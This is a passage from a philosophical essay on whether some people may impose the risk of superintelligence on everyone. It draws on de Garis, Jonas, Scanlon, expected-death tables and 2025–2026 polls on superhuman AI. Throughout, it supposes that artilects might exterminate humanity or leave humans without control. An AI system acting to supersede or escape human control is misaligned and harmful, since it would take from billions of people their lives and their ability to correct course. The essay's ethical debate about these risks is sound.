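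Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, calls the old formulation of humanism naive. In her view, the Enlightenment's ideal human was a rational individual who determined his own life entirely, and that ideal was gendered and racialised and overlooked the care and concern that hold communities together. She also counts speciesism among classical humanism's faults, but doesn't conclude that humans should be cast aside.

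Vallor can concede part of Page's charge and still want humanity to continue. She can give animals, and perhaps machines, more consideration than earlier humanists did without leaving the world to them. Samuel's question about what people should become is much harder, and humanists may disagree for centuries about brain implants or edited genes. But they can refuse to be replaced without settling it, and being replaced would prevent them from ever doing so.

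## May some people take this risk for everyone?

People who want humanity to continue can refuse to build its replacement, but that won't protect them if somebody else builds it. Suppose the builders do have a drive to expand, that the drive is good, and that they fully endorse it. Edmund Hillary could have said the same about his wish to climb Everest. In recent decades, about one per cent of the people who climbed above Everest's base camp have died there, and we generally let adults take such a risk. A builder who accepts a one per cent chance that superintelligence will kill everyone runs about the same personal risk as the climber, but she also imposes it on eight billion other people.

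### Cosmist inconsideration

De Garis predicts that Terrans will call the Cosmists "supremely selfish", because artilects that turned against their makers would kill the Terrans too. He calls this complaint "Cosmist inconsideration". Climbers also put other people at risk, including the Sherpas they depend on and sometimes their rescuers. But a Sherpa can turn down the job, while Terrans couldn't avoid the risk because they have nowhere else to live.

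The Terrans take the complaint too far. In de Garis's book, they argue that humanity must keep the risk at zero, which it can do only by never building an artilect. Nobody could live by a zero-risk rule, because even a laboratory that studies viruses to make vaccines carries a tiny chance of catastrophe. The Terrans also conclude that they would be justified in killing a few million Cosmists to save billions of people. If that started the gigadeath war de Garis predicts, they would have risked the lives of people who never agreed to it, which is what they accuse the Cosmists of doing.

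### Jonas on gambling with humanity

In *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas (1972) asked what people may do with powers that could end human history. He observed that older moral rules, such as loving one's neighbour, were about people who lived at the same time and could affect each other directly. Nobody needed a rule about the survival of the species, because nobody could wipe it out. He proposed that people should now act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life".

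Jonas saw that he couldn't derive this rule from Kant, who told people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. A person can will, without contradiction, that humanity enjoy itself for a while and then end. The duty to keep humanity going needs another foundation, and near the end of the essay Jonas admits that "here is where I get stuck".

Jonas tried to supply the foundation in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (first published in German in 1979). According to the Claremont Review of Books, he argued that living things have purposes, and that life by its nature prefers being to not being. His argument also faces the is-ought gap. He has to explain why people should respect life's drive to continue, just as a Cosmist has to explain why people should obey the drive to strive.

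The book also contains an argument that doesn't need this foundation. Almost everything people do affects others, so everybody gambles a little with what belongs to somebody else. Jonas doesn't forbid that, but he asks how much they may stake and for what purpose. A statesman may risk the whole nation in a war if the nation would otherwise perish, but not to improve a tolerable life. By the same reasoning, nobody may ever stake "the existence or essence of man as a whole". The word "essence" extends the rule beyond extinction, so Jonas would presumably consider the gamble lost even if people still existed in Bernal's zoo.

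Jonas's exception for emergencies would allow people to build a superintelligence if nothing else could deflect an approaching asteroid. Someone with good evidence that humanity will destroy itself without such a machine could also appeal to the exception. The drive to expand doesn't qualify, because humanity would survive staying at home, even if people found it frustrating.

When forecasts conflict, Jonas wants people to give more weight to the bad one, a method he calls the "heuristics of fear". Anyone can imagine a disaster, so the method needs a lower limit on probability. Physicists faced this problem in 1942, when some of them worried that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. According to an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million.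 Calculations soon persuaded the physicists that it couldn't happen. Even Compton's limit would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths in the world of the 1940s, and the public knew nothing about it. A one per cent risk is more than three thousand times Compton's limit.

Jonas's essay also casts doubt on whether the drive for expansion is simply human nature. It quotes a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at how man sails the winter sea, ploughs the earth and traps the birds. Jonas finds no hint in it that these feats begin an endless conquest. He thinks the ancients made tools to meet particular needs and looked for their real vocation elsewhere. Modern technology, he argues, has become an "infinite forward-thrust of the race". Each success earns its makers prestige and leaves a larger artificial world for people like them to run, so the toolmaking side of human nature grows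 at the expense of the others. If he is right, some of what builders take to be human nature may come from working in a technological society. One chorus is weak evidence about the Greeks, who founded colonies from Spain to the Black Sea. But the feedback he describes is plausible, and it is a reason for restraint because it keeps technology advancing whether or not anyone has judged the next step wise.

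### Could anyone reasonably object?

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) offers a more exact test. On his contractualist view, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. They must be looking for principles that others can accept too, so a person can't reject one just because it burdens him. He has to weigh his objection against others' objections to the alternatives.

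Scanlon makes these comparisons one person at a time. He imagines that Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station and is suffering painful electric shocks. The staff can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match that millions of people are watching. Scanlon thinks they should do so at once, because no single viewer has a complaint as serious as Jones's and the number of viewers doesn't matter.

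A principle might let people build a machine with a one per cent chance of killing everyone if they feel a strong enough drive to build it. A Terran can object that this exposes her and her children to death for a wish she doesn't share. A builder can object to a principle that forbids the machine, because he would have to give up his life's work. That is a real loss, but he would keep his life and could find other work. The Terran's objection is stronger, and it would still be stronger if a million more builders were disappointed.

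A dying patient's objection to a ban is harder to answer. Suppose she has a few months left, and superintelligence would give her a one-in-ten chance of thirty more years, an average gain of three years. A healthy woman of twenty with sixty years ahead loses 0.6 years on average from a one per cent risk of death. If only these quantities mattered, the patient's objection to a ban would be stronger than the healthy woman's objection to the risk, however many healthy people shared that risk.

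However, it also matters that the builders would be imposing the danger on other people. We let an ambulance driver go through a red light, which puts pedestrians at a very small risk. We wouldn't let her drive through a crowd if everyone in it had a one per cent chance of dying, however ill her passenger was. A weaker machine might also cure the patient, and she would be just as happy with that. The patient's argument is about illness, so it doesn't support building artilects simply because it can be done.

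### Eighty million expected deaths

Many philosophers think Scanlon is wrong to ignore totals, so we should also judge the builders by totals. A one per cent chance of killing all eight billion people would, averaged over many such gambles, kill eighty million per gamble, although any single gamble would kill either everyone or no one. Eighty million is roughly the number of people who died in the Second World War, or 67 years of road deaths at the current worldwide rate.

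Some of those people would willingly take the risk, so we can leave their deaths out. If each death means forty lost years of life, the table shows how much each willing person would have to gain, in years of life or something equally valuable, to offset the expected loss to the unwilling.

| Who is willing | Expected deaths among the unwilling | Gain needed for each willing person |
|---|---|---|
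| Half of humanity | 40 million | 0.4 years |
| A tenth of humanity | 72 million | 3.6 years |
| A hundredth of humanity | 79 million | 40 years |
| 100,000 builders | 80 million | 32,000 years |

If half of humanity were willing, a machine that cured a few common diseases could easily provide enough benefit. If the builders alone gained, it is hard to imagine any satisfaction worth 32,000 years of life to each of them. In the table, one person's gain can make up for another's death, which Scanlon would reject, and future generations are left out. But even on these generous terms, the builders need to show that the machine would help a very large number of people, since their own longing to build it hardly affects the total.

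### Progress, delay and unborn machines

A Cosmist may reply that all progress imposes risks. The first motorists endangered pedestrians without asking them, and if pedestrians could have vetoed cars, we might still be using horses. But today's pedestrians also benefit from ambulances and delivery vans. The law limits how fast people drive, courts make careless drivers pay, and a manufacturer can recall a dangerous model. After extinction there would be nobody to compensate and nobody to recall the machine.

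A stronger reply is that refusing to build superintelligence could also lead to deaths. About sixty million people die every year, or roughly three-quarters of one per cent of everyone alive. If a superintelligence would end all those deaths at once, and we count only people alive now, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. Bostrom's calculation, which includes everyone who might ever live, would justify a far longer delay for the same reduction in risk. But it is extravagant to assume that the machine would save everyone from the day it was switched on. If it saved only a tenth of those who would otherwise die, a tenth of that reduction in risk would be enough to justify a year's delay.

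De Garis's Cosmists also say that leaving evolution at the human level would be a "cosmic tragedy", and they could add that future artilects have a claim to exist. But if beings who may never exist have such a claim, so do all the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. If such beings have no claim, then not building artilects doesn't wrong them.

These replies depend on treating risks consistently, saving lives and valuing artilects, not on the drive to expand. They would be just as strong if engineers found building superintelligence tedious. The drive adds only that the people who have to stop would be disappointed.

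### What people say they want

De Garis ends his talks with a yes-or-no vote. He describes artilects as godlike in their intelligence and asks whether audience members "feel personally that humanity should build artilects" even though very advanced ones might choose to exterminate the human race. The vote usually splits about 50/50, and sometimes 60/40 in either direction.

These votes are weak evidence of what humanity thinks. The voters chose to attend a talk on artilects and had just listened to a man who finds them magnificent and terrifying. He doesn't report how many people voted. The question also doesn't specify a probability, so one person might say yes with a one-in-a-million chance in mind, while another might say no because they imagine a chance of one in two.

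Pollsters have asked broader samples of Americans related questions. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) defined superhuman AI for respondents as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. The institute campaigns against the race to build such systems, but it told respondents both that supporters expect enormous benefits and that critics warn of extreme risks. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) recruited likely voters from opt-in online panels and weighted the results to match the electorate. The Argument (2026) asked registered voters about extinction. The questions below are paraphrases.

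| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How should superhuman AI be developed, if at all? | 64% said never, or only once it is shown to be safe and controllable |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 US likely voters | Should companies hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it? | 82% agreed, 8% disagreed |
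| Same survey | Same sample | Temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, or mandatory safety standards? | 21% chose the ban, 66% the standards |
| Same survey | Same sample | The same ban, or no regulation? | 63% chose the ban, 17% no regulation |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 US registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% said it was likely |

The wording matters, since support for the same ban tripled when the alternative was no regulation. People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, so the true figure may be lower than 82%. But in all the surveys, few people want to go ahead without proof of safety. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that only 5% wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible, while 30% wanted nobody ever to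 build it. Most people fall between the Cosmists and the Terrans and would accept such a machine if somebody could show that it was safe.

The Future of Life Institute also found that 56% of respondents considered space exploration and colonisation a good reason to develop superhuman AI, while 66% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to. So expansion appeals to many people, but not enough to make them willing to accept the danger. Respondents who worked in AI or machine learning were more willing, with 52% supporting unrestricted development, though there can't have been many of them in a sample of 2,000.

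None of these questions was about whether AI should succeed humanity, and somebody who wants superintelligence to cure cancer may be appalled by the idea of a successor. The answers also don't show strong feelings. Only 6% of the voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their top two issues, which is little evidence that the public is about to fight de Garis's war. General surveys also show unease. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, but the question covered AI of every kind. All these respondents were American, but Americans are only about 4% of the people a superintelligence might kill.

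### Who could agree on humanity's behalf?

Even if most people voted to take the risk, the rest wouldn't have consented. A doctor can't enrol a patient in a dangerous drug trial just because the patient's neighbours voted for it. Volunteers can also leave a trial whenever they like, but nobody could opt out of this risk.

Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict, since one stubborn person could then stop any public project. Governments impose some risks on people who object, such as by building a nuclear power station near their town. Such risks are easier to accept when the objectors had a fair hearing, share in the electricity and can campaign to close the plant later. If a decision led to supersession, even the people who had voted for it could not campaign to reverse it later. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to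 set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which includes being able to change those goals. By this definition, humanity could use its control to choose to build such machines and then lose the ability to change its mind.

Chin and colleagues also note that a group may fail to "come together" to choose goals. Humanity has no body that could plausibly choose for it. In the United Nations General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, and five governments can veto Security Council resolutions. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, international scientific organisations and government regulators were among the top choices. The companies developing AI came fourth, but in the pauses of 2026, a company decided when to resume. Scientists are the right people to estimate the danger, but their expertise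 doesn't settle whether other people should have to bear it.

A treaty would have a better claim to legitimacy if governments representing most of humanity agreed to it after a long public debate and kept the power to stop the work. Such a treaty might justify a small risk in return for benefits that the objectors would share. It is much harder to see how it could justify a one per cent risk of extinction taken because some people long to build artilects.

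Unborn people can't take part in any such debate. As Jonas says, they have no lobby, and by the time they could complain, the culprits will be gone. They can't consent to any decision, even a good one, so we have to act as their trustees. Parents may agree to an operation with a one per cent risk of death if their child needs it, but their own love of climbing doesn't justify taking a toddler up Everest.

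It is less clear whether extinction would wrong the people who would never be born because of it. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns has argued that on Scanlon's theory it wouldn't, because someone who never exists has no complaint. The objections would have to come from people alive at the time, who would lose their lives and their hopes for the future. But if humanity survived and lost control, later generations could object that their ancestors had risked losing it.

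Our descendants might not object if they had never known anything else. Jonas considered descendants who don't mind having lost their human dignity and vocation. According to the Claremont Review of Books, he thought their failure to protest would be "the gravest accusation" against the people responsible. He might be right, because people can be content while being deceived, like the inhabitants of Bernal's zoo.
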